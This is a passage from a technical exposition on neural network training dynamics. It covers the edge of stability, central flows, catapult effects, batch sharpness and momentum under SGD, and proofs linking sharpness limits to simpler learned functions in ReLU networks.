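The sharpness neither rises nor falls over a full cycle, so the average of x² must be 2α/β. In the 39 steps of the valley example, it is 4.0, as expected. Substituting this average into the gradient formula, where the term in x averages to zero, gives the average direction of training:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\left(\nabla L + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\nabla S\right) = -\left(\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla S}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}\,\nabla S\right).$$

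The right-hand side is ordinary gradient flow without the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. On average, gradient descent therefore lowers the loss as fast as it can without letting the sharpness rise above 2/η. This is called projected gradient descent. Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to such a path under certain conditions, including that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold.

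Several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together, and their oscillations affect one another in ways that are hard to follow step by step. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* by describing only the average path, which they call the central flow. They required that no eigenvalue rise above 2/η and that oscillation occur only in directions where the curvature equals 2/η. Because the variance of the oscillation also cannot be negative, these conditions determine its strength in every direction. Before any eigenvalue reaches the threshold, the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

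They tested the central flow on six kinds of network, including a convolutional network, a Transformer and an LSTM, trained on image data or a sorting task. The central flow accurately predicted the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed training loss, while gradient flow drifted away from the actual path once training reached the edge of stability. Adding the gradient penalty of Barrett and Dherin to gradient flow slightly improved the match before the edge of stability, but the modified flow failed to match the path at the edge.

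The central flow also explains why the loss goes up and down while training makes progress. The weights bounce between the walls of a valley, where the loss is higher than on the floor. When the weights oscillate along a single direction, the curvature in that direction is 2/η, so the bouncing adds x²/η to the loss on average. With η = 0.01 and an average x² of 0.001, it adds 0.1. The loss on the valley floor never rises along the central flow, but it falls more slowly than under gradient flow because the sharpness limit removes part of the gradient.

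A higher learning rate therefore moves the weights along the average path faster. It also lowers the limit on sharpness, which can change the path.

The derivation of the central flow is heuristic, and the main evidence for it is its accuracy in experiments. The method covers only full-batch training without momentum, and computing the flow takes so much computation that Cohen, Damian and colleagues could test it only on small networks and datasets. The flow is less accurate at large learning rates and in networks with ReLU units or other non-smooth components, and it usually works better with squared loss than with cross-entropy. It also averages out the loss spikes and the fluctuations in sharpness, which Marion's Edge Flow reproduces by tracking the oscillation explicitly.

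### Simple models with proofs

Theorists have proved that training can converge at the edge of stability for some simple losses. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) studied losses that depend only on the product of two weights, ab, including binary cross-entropy. The minima form a curve, as in the model f(x) = abx. Near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the product starts to alternate between two values on opposite sides of the best one. Meanwhile, a² + b² gradually falls, which lowers the sharpness. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the weights converge to a minimum with sharpness just under 2/η.

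Whether gradient descent reaches the edge of stability depends on the shape of the loss. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu et al., 2023) compared functions with the same minima but different shapes away from them. When the loss and its curvature changed moderately, gradient descent with a large learning rate ended with sharpness near 2/η. When they changed very steeply, the edge of stability could disappear, and the final sharpness stayed below 1/η. In the paper's neural network experiments, the loss and activation function also affected whether the edge of stability appeared, and batch normalization could bring it back.

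### Starting above the threshold: the catapult

In the runs described so far, sharpness mostly starts low and rises to the threshold. If the learning rate is very large, sharpness may already exceed 2/η at the start. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that training can still succeed. The loss first rises sharply, and the weights then reach a flatter region, where the loss can fall. The paper calls this the catapult effect.

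They derived it exactly for a linear network with n hidden units and a single training example, with input 1 and target 0. Let f be the network's output, so that the loss is f²/2. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly the output responds to the weights. In wide networks, it is close to the sharpness. Gradient descent gives

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta\lambda_t f_t + \frac{\eta^2}{n} f_t^3, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\,(4 - \eta\lambda_t)\, f_t^2.$$

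While f is small compared with √n, λ barely changes and f evolves as it would on a quadratic loss. If ηλ is between 2 and 4, f grows in magnitude at every step. Once f²/n is large enough to matter, λ falls, because 4 − ηλ is positive. For example, if n = 1,000, η = 1.5, f = 1 and λ = 2, then λ is above the threshold 2/η, which is about 1.33.

| Step | Output f | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
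| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99.4 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 184.9 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 36.9 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

The loss rises about 370-fold in five steps and then falls toward zero, while λ settles at about 0.12. With a learning rate below 1, λ would stay near 2. So a larger learning rate leads to a flatter minimum of the same loss, even without noise. If η exceeds 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial value of λ, both λ and f grow and training diverges.

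Lewkowycz and colleagues then tested these predictions on deep networks trained with squared loss, including a fully connected network on MNIST and a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. When η was between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss spiked for fewer than ten steps and λ fell below 2/η. ReLU networks could train with learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the limit in the linear model.

The evidence on accuracy was less consistent. With a fixed number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from learning rates above 2/λ₀, but runs with small learning rates had made less progress by the end. When every run had the same product of learning rate and number of steps, the Wide-ResNet still did best above 2/λ₀. For a smaller convolutional network, accuracy was about the same at every learning rate that trained successfully and did not correlate with λ.

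The catapult happens early in training, and progressive sharpening can then raise the sharpness back to 2/η. Cohen and colleagues suggested viewing training at the edge of stability as an endless series of tiny catapults. Cohen, Damian and colleagues later qualified this comparison because the motion is more complicated when several eigenvalues are at the threshold.

### A limit on curvature is not a limit on complexity

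These results show that the learning rate can limit curvature without any gradient noise. The limit is 2/η, and it often determines the sharpness in ordinary full-batch training. In the VGG network, it kept the sharpness at about 12.5, when it could otherwise have reached 2,227.6.

But lower sharpness does not by itself make the learned function simpler. If the model f(x) = abx is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, every minimum gives the same function, f(x) = x, whatever its sharpness. With a learning rate of 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4. Gradient descent cannot settle at a = 2, b = ½, where the sharpness is 4.25, but it can settle at a = b = 1, where the sharpness is 2.

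With cross-entropy loss, a classifier that already fits its training data can lower its sharpness by scaling up all its scores, without moving the decision boundary. Cohen, Damian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats the loss as a black box and does not explain how the sharpness limit affects what the network learns.

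## Mini-batch training at the edge of stability

Almost everyone trains with small batches instead of the full dataset. The sharpness then levels off below 2/η, and at a lower value for smaller batches. Full-batch gradient descent would be stable at that value, so it is unclear what stops the sharpness from rising further. Cohen and colleagues found a sign that SGD also trains near a stability limit. Some updates raised the expected training loss and others lowered it, whereas updates with a smaller learning rate or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently. The paper left open how to measure that limit.

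### Batch sharpness

Each SGD step follows the gradient of one batch's loss, and that loss can curve more steeply than the full loss. Suppose the losses on two training examples each have a curvature of 20, but in perpendicular directions. The full loss is the average of the two, so its curvature is only 10 in either direction. A batch containing one of the examples has a curvature of 20 in the direction of its step.

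Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore measured curvature on the batches themselves. Let $g_S$ and $H_S$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch S. They defined

$$\text{batch sharpness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S\left[g_S^\top H_S\, g_S\right]}{\mathbb{E}_S\left[\lVert g_S\rVert^2\right]}.$$

This is the average curvature of the batch loss along the batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches with large gradients. In the example above it is 20, while λ_max is 10.

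2/η matters here for the same reason as in full-batch training. If the batch loss is quadratic, one step changes it by $-\eta\lVert g_S\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 g_S^\top H_S\, g_S$. The average of this change over batches is negative exactly when batch sharpness is below 2/η. Above 2/η, steps overshoot far enough that, on average, they raise the loss of the batch used to compute them.

SGD can diverge even when the curvature of the full loss is below the stability threshold. Suppose two examples have one-dimensional losses with the same minimum at x = 0 but different curvatures, and SGD trains on one example per step with η = 0.1. The stability threshold is then 2/η = 20.

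| Curvatures of the two examples | λ_max of the full loss | Batch sharpness | Factors per step | Average change in x² per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 15 | 15 | −0.5, −0.5 | × 0.25 |
| 2 and 28 | 15 | 27.9 | 0.8, −1.8 | × 1.94 |
| 2 and 21 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 0.8, −1.1 | × 0.93 |

The first two rows have the same λ_max, but SGD converges in the first and diverges in the second. In the third row, batch sharpness is slightly above the threshold and SGD still converges. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that, on a quadratic loss, gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin. The third row shows that the theorem needs further conditions, so the main evidence for the threshold is experimental.

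They trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a small residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. Batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered around 2/η at every batch size and learning rate they tried. They found the same on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. λ_max stopped rising when batch sharpness reached 2/η, and stayed lower for smaller batches.

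They also changed the settings during training. When they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size, the loss spiked, and batch sharpness then settled at the threshold again. The spike could not have been predicted from λ_max, which had been below both the old and the new threshold. Reducing the batch size does not immediately change λ_max, because the full loss stays the same. When they lowered the learning rate or enlarged the batch, progressive sharpening resumed. λ_max then rose, but not as far as in a run that had used the smaller learning rate from the start.

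### Noise-driven and curvature-driven oscillation

With a constant learning rate, SGD never stops moving, because each batch pulls the weights toward a slightly different place. This movement alone does not show that the learning rate is limiting the curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano illustrate the difference with two examples whose losses are ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². With one example per step, the update is

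$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,x_t \pm \eta,$$

where the sign is random. In the long run, the average of x² is η/(2 − η). At η = 0.1, the typical distance from the minimum is 0.23, and at η = 0.5 it is 0.58. The curvature is 1 throughout, far below the thresholds of 20 and 4. The weights keep moving because of noise, and a larger learning rate only makes them move farther.

Other measures can equal 2/η even in this example. The average squared batch gradient is 2/(2 − η) and the average squared full gradient is η/(2 − η), so their ratio is always 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano multiply the batch gradients by the full Hessian in the numerator, which changes nothing here because the curvature is 1, and call the ratio the gradient-noise interaction. In neural networks, it reached 2/η within a few steps and stayed there for most of training, even on a version of CIFAR-10 they had made so easy that the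 sharpness barely rose. When they changed the learning rate on this dataset, the ratio moved to the new 2/η, but λ_max did not change.

The two kinds of oscillation can be told apart by how the loss responds to a higher learning rate or a smaller batch size. Noise-driven oscillation grows somewhat and settles again. Curvature-driven oscillation becomes unstable, so the loss spikes and the weights move to a different region. In one experiment, the learning rate was doubled, which halves the threshold. The loss spiked if batch sharpness was above the new threshold, but not if it was below, even though the gradient-noise interaction was already at 2/η.

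### Deriving the sharpness gap

Batch sharpness does not directly give the level at which λ_max settles. Liao and colleagues derived a formula for that level by adding gradient noise to the self-stabilization equations of Damian and colleagues. In those equations, x is the displacement along the most sharply curved direction u, y is the sharpness in excess of 2/η, α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β is the strength of the opposing force. Liao and colleagues compute β without the part of the sharpness gradient that points along u. Let ζ be the component of the gradient noise along u, with mean zero and variance σ². Then

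$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t - \eta\zeta_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y_{t+1}-y_t] \approx \eta\left(\alpha - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2]\right).$$

When the sharpness has settled, the average of y no longer changes, so the average of x² must be 2α/β, as it is without noise. But each step now adds η²σ² to the average of x², and the factor 1 + ηy has to remove the same amount:

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = (1+\eta\bar y)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] + \eta^2\sigma^2.$$

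Here ȳ is the average of y, which the derivation treats as uncorrelated with x². Dropping the tiny term in (ηȳ)² gives ȳ = −ησ²/(2𝔼[x²]). Substituting 2α/β for the average of x² gives the level at which the sharpness S settles:

$$S \approx \frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}.$$

Mini-batch noise widens the oscillation, and the wider oscillation lowers the sharpness faster than progressive sharpening raises it. The sharpness falls until the oscillation decays fast enough to offset the widening from the noise.

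In the narrowing valley of the previous section, η was 0.1, α was 2 and β was 1. If the noise variance σ² is 80, the formula gives a gap of 0.1 × 80/8 = 1, so the sharpness settles near 19 instead of 20. Since σ² falls as 1/B, doubling the batch size halves it to 40 and the gap to 0.5, if α and β stay the same. With the full batch, the noise and the gap are both zero.

The derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold and that α, β and the Hessian stay constant while the sharpness settles. It also assumes fairly weak noise, although the gap is largest when the noise is strong.

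### Testing the formula

Liao and colleagues reused the small tanh network and the 5,000-image setup of Cohen and colleagues, with squared loss and a threshold of 200.

| Batch size | Sharpness | Relative to the threshold of 200 | Below the full-batch run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 190.8 | −9.2 | 17.0 |
| 1,000 | 207.4 | +7.4 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 (full batch) | 207.8 | +7.8 | – |

The full-batch run settled slightly above 200, and the gap was measured from that value. The formula predicts that the gap is inversely proportional to batch size, which gives a line of slope −1 on logarithmic axes. The fitted slope over five batch sizes was −1.27 (R² = 0.98), so halving the batch size multiplied the gap by about 2.4 instead of 2.

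The measured noise variance σ² also fell faster than 1/B, with a slope of −1.21. Sampling batches without replacement from only 5,000 images explains a little of this, since it would steepen the slope to about −1.07 over this range. The gap therefore followed the noise variance closely, as the formula predicts, and much of the difference between its slope and −1 came from the noise rather than from the link between noise and sharpness.

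The gap depended heavily on the network. At B = 50 it was 8% of the full-batch sharpness for the tanh network and 35% for a convolutional network, whose sharpness fell from 202 to 131. The formula did not predict these sizes because Liao and colleagues could not measure α reliably. Their measurements were often negative, which would make the gap negative too. They attribute this to measuring at the oscillating weights instead of on the smooth path between the oscillations.

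Raising the learning rate η from 0.005 to 0.02 at B = 200 shrank the gap from 4.27 to 2.29. Under the formula, the gap would grow in proportion to η if α, β and σ² did not depend on it. These landscape quantities must therefore change with the learning rate, in a way the formula does not specify.

Andreyev and Beneventano had tested for a power law in the batch size and found none. Their curves bent at a critical batch size, and the level of λ_max also depended on the scale of the initial weights and the amount of training data. Part of the disagreement may come from their baseline of 2/η. In the table above, the gap from 2/η changes sign between B = 50 and B = 1,000, so no power law can fit it.

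Their experiments with artificial noise are a more serious problem for the formula. They compared SGD at B = 16 with gradient descent plus Gaussian noise. When the noise affected only the gradient, λ_max rose to 2/η, even when the noise had the same covariance as batch noise. It stayed well below 2/η only when they randomly reweighted the examples, which changes both the gradient and the curvature of the loss at each step. The formula includes only gradient noise, so it predicts that λ_max stays below 2/η in both cases. The scaling test of Liao and colleagues cannot separate the effects of gradient noise and varying curvature, because they used real batches, whose curvature also varies less as the batch grows.

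Batch sharpness also behaved unexpectedly in Liao and colleagues' runs. At B = 100 it was about 183, below both the threshold and the full-batch sharpness of about 200, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano usually found it above λ_max. Liao and colleagues defined it slightly differently, averaging the curvature over batches without giving more weight to those with large gradients. In the one-dimensional example with curvatures 2 and 28, this change lowers batch sharpness from 27.9 to 15.

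The loss function mattered even more. When Liao and colleagues trained the convolutional network with cross-entropy, the sharpness peaked at roughly 85 to 105 and then fell to between 14 and 18, at every batch size and with the full batch. It stayed well below the threshold of 200, so neither the threshold nor the noise explains its final value. Andreyev and Beneventano observed the effects of batch size with squared loss, so there is much less evidence for these effects in classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

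### Momentum reverses with batch size

In full-batch training, momentum raises the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + m)/η, where m is the fraction of the previous update that carries over. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that momentum lowers the limit when batches are small. Batch sharpness settled near 2(1 − m)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + m)/η for large ones.

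| η = 0.01 | Level of batch sharpness |
|---|---|
| No momentum | 200 |
| m = 0.9, small batches | 20 |
| m = 0.9, large batches | 380 |

The reason is how successive gradients add up. In full-batch training near the threshold, the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other, so the gradient changes sign at every step. The accumulated gradients then partly cancel, and their sum is 1 − m + m² − … = 1/(1 + m) times the current one. Momentum therefore shortens the effective step and allows more curvature. Noise from separate batches does not alternate in sign. Each batch gradient is multiplied by η in the current step, ηm in the next, ηm² in the one after that, and so on, for a total of η/(1 − m). At m = 0.9, the effective step is ten times as long as without momentum, and the threshold is one-tenth as high.

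For a one-dimensional quadratic loss, the paper derives the largest stable learning rate exactly. If the curvature of a random batch has mean a and variance s², then

$$\frac{1}{\eta_{\max}} = \frac{a}{2(1+m)} + \frac{s^2}{2a(1-m)}.$$

The variance s² falls roughly as 1/B, so the second term dominates for small batches and disappears for the full batch. The limits for a = 10 are as follows.

| Variance of batch curvature s² | η_max without momentum | η_max with m = 0.9 |
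|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.319 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.019 |

Momentum nearly doubles the largest stable learning rate when all batches have the same curvature, but cuts it about fivefold when curvature varies strongly between batches.

At B = 4, SGD with η = 0.01 and momentum training with η = 0.001 and m = 0.9 ended with about the same λ_max, but their weights followed different paths to different networks. When Andreyev and colleagues raised m from 0.9 to 0.95 partway through a run with B = 16, the loss spiked, and training then settled at a lower sharpness. They have not proved that batch sharpness determines stability with momentum, and their argument for small batches relies on the earlier theorem for plain SGD.

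On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the small-batch regime covered batch sizes of at most 16. The level rises gradually from one value to the other over a wide range of batch sizes between the two regimes, and much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls in this range.

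## From low curvature to a simpler function

The learning rate limits the sharpness at which full-batch gradient descent can settle, and with small batches the sharpness usually levels off lower still. Whether this makes the learned function simpler depends on how sharp the minima of complicated functions must be. For example, the model f(x) = abx with a single training example x = 1, y = c has minima wherever ab = c, and their sharpness is a² + b². Since a² + b² − 2|ab| = (|a| − |b|)² ≥ 0, the sharpness is at least 2|c|, so fitting a steeper line requires a sharper minimum. With η = 0.2, the limit on sharpness is 10. Gradient descent can settle on a line of slope 1, whose flattest minimum has sharpness 2, but not on a line of slope 10, where the flattest minimum has sharpness 20.

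With only one example, the data determine the slope. When many functions fit the data, the same limit on curvature can exclude some of them.

### One input: a limit on bending

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved a bound of this kind for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k \max(0,\, w_k x - b_k) + \beta.$$

The graph of f consists of straight pieces that meet at bends. Neuron k switches on or off at the point $t_k = b_k/w_k$, where it changes the slope by $|v_k w_k|$. A minimum is stable if its sharpness is at most 2/η. Suppose that the loss is half the mean squared error and that the network fits every training example exactly. Then every stable minimum satisfies

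$$\int |f''(x)|\, g(x)\, dx \le \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The second derivative f″ is zero on the straight pieces, so the integral is the sum of the changes of slope at the bends, each multiplied by the weight g at that point. Raising the learning rate η lowers this sum.

The weight g comes from the curvature that each neuron adds to the loss. When the network fits every example, the Hessian is the average over the examples of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient. Consider a neuron with positive $w$ that switches on at t. Let P be the share of training inputs above t, s their average distance from t, and m their average value. The neuron's output weight v, input weight w and bias b then contribute wPs, vPm and −vP to the average gradient. The sum of their squares is

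$$w^2P^2s^2 + v^2P^2(1+m^2) \;\ge\; 2\,|vw|\,P^2 s\sqrt{1+m^2},$$

by the same inequality as for a² + b². The factor after 2|vw| is the weight of a neuron that is active to the right of t. For a neuron active to the left, P, s and m describe the inputs below t, and g(t) is the smaller of the two values. The output bias β adds 1, so the sharpness is at least 1 + 2∫|f″|g, whichever parameters represent f. Combining this with the limit of 2/η gives the theorem.

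If the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the function has a single bend, the theorem allows at most the following change of slope:

| Position of the bend | Weight g | Largest change of slope, η = 0.1 | Largest change of slope, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 68 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,100 | 8,700 |

The limit is much tighter in the middle of the data than near the edge. A neuron that switches on at 0.9 is active for only 5% of the inputs, and its output there is small, so changing its weights barely affects the loss. Beyond the last training input, g is zero, so the function can bend freely.

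Mulayoff and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network three times from the same starting point, each time with a different learning rate. Larger learning rates gave smoother functions, especially in the middle of the data, but the function from the largest one still bent strongly outside the data's range. In another run, they tripled the learning rate when training was close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother function.

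The nonlinearity matters here because, as Mulayoff and colleagues point out, minima of deep linear networks can be equally sharp even when they represent different functions. In those networks, stability therefore favors some weights over others without favoring any particular function.

### Noisy labels in one dimension

Real labels contain errors, so a network that fits all of them exactly has overfitted. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to networks that do not fit the data exactly by adding a term $x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}$ to the right-hand side. Here $x_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of any input, or 1 if that is larger, and $L$ is the training loss.

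They then showed that, for a given learning rate, stable minima cannot fit noise once there are enough examples. If the labels of n evenly spaced inputs are pure noise with standard deviation σ, neighboring inputs are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so a function through all the points has slopes of order σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at most of the n points, which makes the total bending of order σn². The weight g reduces this total only by a constant factor, while the stability bound is about 1/η. Gradient descent can settle on such a function only if η is at most of order 1/n², so with ten times as many examples, the learning rate must be about a hundred times smaller.

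Qiao and colleagues also showed that, in any interval where g stays above a fixed constant, the generalization gap for stable minima shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), apart from logarithmic factors. For evenly spread inputs, the middle two thirds of the range is such an interval. The bound tightens as η grows. If the network also fits the noisy labels at least as closely as the true function does, its squared distance from the true function falls as n^(−4/5), the best possible rate for functions with limited total bending. Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, cannot do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case.

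A very large learning rate can raise test error because the stable functions may be too smooth to follow the true function. In the paper's experiments, test error first fell and then rose as the learning rate increased. The theorems describe the minima where gradient descent could settle, but they do not prove that it reaches one with low training error.

### A bound on the number of decision regions

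Smoothness is only one meaning of simplicity. Li and colleagues, who measured region counts at different learning rates, also proved a bound on the count itself. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and p neurons,

$$f_W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i \max(0,\, w_i^\top x),$$

where each output weight $a_i$ is 1 or −1 and stays fixed during training. The sign of $f_W(x)$ determines which of two labels the network gives x. Training uses full-batch gradient descent on half the mean squared error over N examples. Every training input has a length of at least r, and no neuron switches exactly at a training input. Let A(x) be the number of neurons that are active at x.

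The proof begins with the segment between two training inputs $x_a$ and $x_b$. Along the segment, $w_i^\top x$ changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign at most once. A neuron that is inactive at both ends is therefore inactive all along the segment, and one that is active at both ends is active throughout. Only neurons that are active at exactly one end switch, and there are at most A(x_a) + A(x_b) of these. If k neurons switch, the score along the segment consists of at most k + 1 straight pieces. A straight piece can cross zero only once, so there are at most k + 1 crossings and k + 2 regions. The number of regions R on the segment therefore satisfies

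$$R(x_a, x_b) \le A(x_a) + A(x_b) + 2.$$

Next, many active neurons make the loss sharp. For a single example x, the gradient of the score with respect to $w_i$ is $a_i x$ if neuron i is active and zero otherwise. Write v(x) for the list of these gradients for all the neurons. Small changes in the weights change the score linearly, so the Hessian of the squared loss on this example is v(x)v(x)ᵀ. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of v(x), which is A(x)‖x‖² and so at least r²A(x). The Hessian of the training loss is the average of N such matrices. None of them has a negative eigenvalue, so they cannot cancel one another, and the curvature along v(x_i) is at least 1/N of what example i contributes:

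$$\lambda_{\max} \ge \frac{r^2}{N} A(x_i) \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Averaging over the N examples gives

$$\lambda_{\max} \ge \frac{r^2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i).$$

The average of A(x_i) is therefore at most Nλ_max/r². Now average the first inequality over random pairs of training inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i) + 2 \;\le\; \frac{2N}{r^2}\,\lambda_{\max} + 2.$$

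Li and colleagues assume, based on experiments on the edge of stability, that the sharpness is of order 1/η late in training. The average number of regions is then at most of order N/(r²η), a bound that falls as the learning rate η rises.

For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000. If each of the 3,072 input numbers has an average square of 1, a typical image has a squared length of about 3,000. With η = 0.1 and a sharpness of 2/η = 20, the bound is about 650 regions per segment. With η = 0.01, it is about 6,500. By comparison, the ResNet18 networks averaged 3.26 regions at the end of training, and the averages for the nine architectures ranged from about 2 to 20.

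The theorem thus gives the right direction for the effect but explains little of its size. Its bound is about 200 times the count for ResNet18, and the theorem does not cover that network because it is deep and all its layers train. The true bound is also looser than 650, because real images vary in length and r is the length of the shortest one.

Much of the slack comes from the second step, which counts only 1/N of each example's curvature. This step is exact when the gradients v(x_i) are perpendicular to one another and have equal lengths. When they overlap, the examples' curvatures add up, and the same sharpness limit allows fewer active neurons. Li and colleagues note that the factor N is unavoidable in the worst case, such as N points on a line with alternating labels, but conjecture that assumptions about the data's structure could reduce it.

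The proof also requires the output weights to be fixed at ±1. If they could shrink, a neuron could be active while adding almost no curvature, so the sharpness would no longer limit the number of active neurons. Mulayoff and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the size of each bend instead of counting neurons.

Batch size appears in neither bound. The inequality with λ_max holds whatever the network's final sharpness, so the lower sharpness found with small batches and squared loss would reduce the limit on the region count, by about a third in the convolutional network of Liao and colleagues. Small batches could plausibly lead to fewer regions this way, but the limit is too loose to show that they do.

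### Many inputs: rarely active neurons

The result that stable minima cannot fit noise depends heavily on there being only one input. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the bound to d inputs. A neuron now has a direction, the unit vector $u_k = w_k/\lVert w_k\rVert$, and a threshold $t_k = b_k/\lVert w_k\rVert$, and it is active beyond the plane at distance $t_k$ from the origin. If all inputs lie within a distance ρ of the origin, every stable solution satisfies

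$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert\; g(u_k,t_k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{1}{2} + (\rho+1)\sqrt{2L}.$$

The weight has the same form as before, with the input measured along $u_k$. For inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, it falls to zero in proportion to (1 − |t|)^(d+2) as the plane approaches the surface. This is because the share of the ball beyond the plane falls as (1 − |t|)^((d+1)/2). The weight contains the square of this share, and the average distance beyond the plane adds another factor of 1 − |t|. At a threshold of t = 0.8, (1 − |t|)^(d+2) is 0.008 for d = 1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for d = 10.

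A neuron that activates only near the surface of a high-dimensional ball can therefore have large weights and add almost nothing to the sharpness. A network can have many such neurons, because the number of separate caps that planes can slice off the ball grows exponentially with the dimension d. Each neuron can fit the noise in the few training points inside its own cap. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

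Stable solutions still generalize as the number of training examples n grows, but slowly. Liang and colleagues proved that in the worst case the generalization gap cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs. Halving the gap takes at least 45 times as much data with ten inputs, and about 47 million times as much with fifty. For networks whose weights are small because of weight decay, the corresponding upper bound is n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

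They found the effect in training as well. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden neurons on 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten inputs, with a noise variance of 1. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness hovered around 2/η, about 2.2. Each neuron was active on at most 10% of the data but kept large weights. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance, so the network had memorized the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, the neurons stayed active on most of the data and the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in both settings, so they do not isolate the effect of the learning rate, but they show that a network trained at a large learning rate, with its sharpness at the stability limit, can overfit badly.

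### The shape of the data

Real images do not fill a ball evenly. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) showed that the strength of the bias depends on data shatterability, which is how easily planes can cut the data into small groups.

Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the worst case. A plane can separate any single point from all the others, so a network can give each example its own neuron. Suppose the neuron for example i is active only on that example, with a hidden output of |y_i| and an output weight of ±1. Its weights and bias then add (y_i² + 2)/n to the curvature. No two neurons are active on the same example, so the sharpness is the largest of these values, and an output bias raises it by at most 1. With 1,000 examples and labels of ±1, the sharpness is at most 1.003. Full-batch gradient descent can settle at this solution with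 any learning rate up to about 1.99, even if the labels are random. When the inputs lie on a line, a single threshold can isolate only the smallest and the largest.

The isolation depends on the neurons' biases. Without them, every switching plane passes through the center of the sphere, and Liang and colleagues report a bound of about n^(−1/4) for evenly spread inputs. The network in the region-count theorem also has no biases.

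Data with fewer effective dimensions are much harder to shatter. If the inputs lie on a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the generalization gap has a bound that falls as n^(−1/(2m+4)), a rate that depends on m but not on the number of input coordinates. Liang and colleagues trained the same network on two datasets with 50 inputs and a noise variance of 1. The network memorized the noise when the data lay on a sphere and had an error of 1.02, compared with 0.07 when the data lay on a union of 20 lines. Most neurons in the network trained on the sphere were active on less than 10% of the data, while many in the network trained on the lines were active on 10% to 40%.

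They also compared MNIST images with random Gaussian inputs, using 30,000 examples of each and generating the labels with the same rule. Gradient descent quickly fitted the label noise on the Gaussian inputs but resisted overfitting on MNIST for tens of thousands of steps. On MNIST, the errors were largest for images at the edge of the data, meaning that some plane through the image has few other images on one side.

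The same learning rate can therefore limit sharpness in a way that favors simple functions on structured data but allows memorization on unstructured data. These proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. For deep classifiers trained with cross-entropy, it is unclear how much of the reduction in region count comes from this mechanism.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument seems to undermine any link between sharpness and the function a network computes. In f(x) = b·max(0, ax), trained on x = 1, y = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same function, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 10,000 at the second.

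The objection does not affect the theorems above, because rescaling cannot lower the sharpness of this function below 2. The lower bound of Mulayoff and colleagues likewise holds for the flattest set of weights that represents f. Low sharpness limits how much the function can bend where the data are. But high sharpness may come from either a complicated function or unbalanced weights, so comparing the sharpness of two networks does not show which function is simpler.

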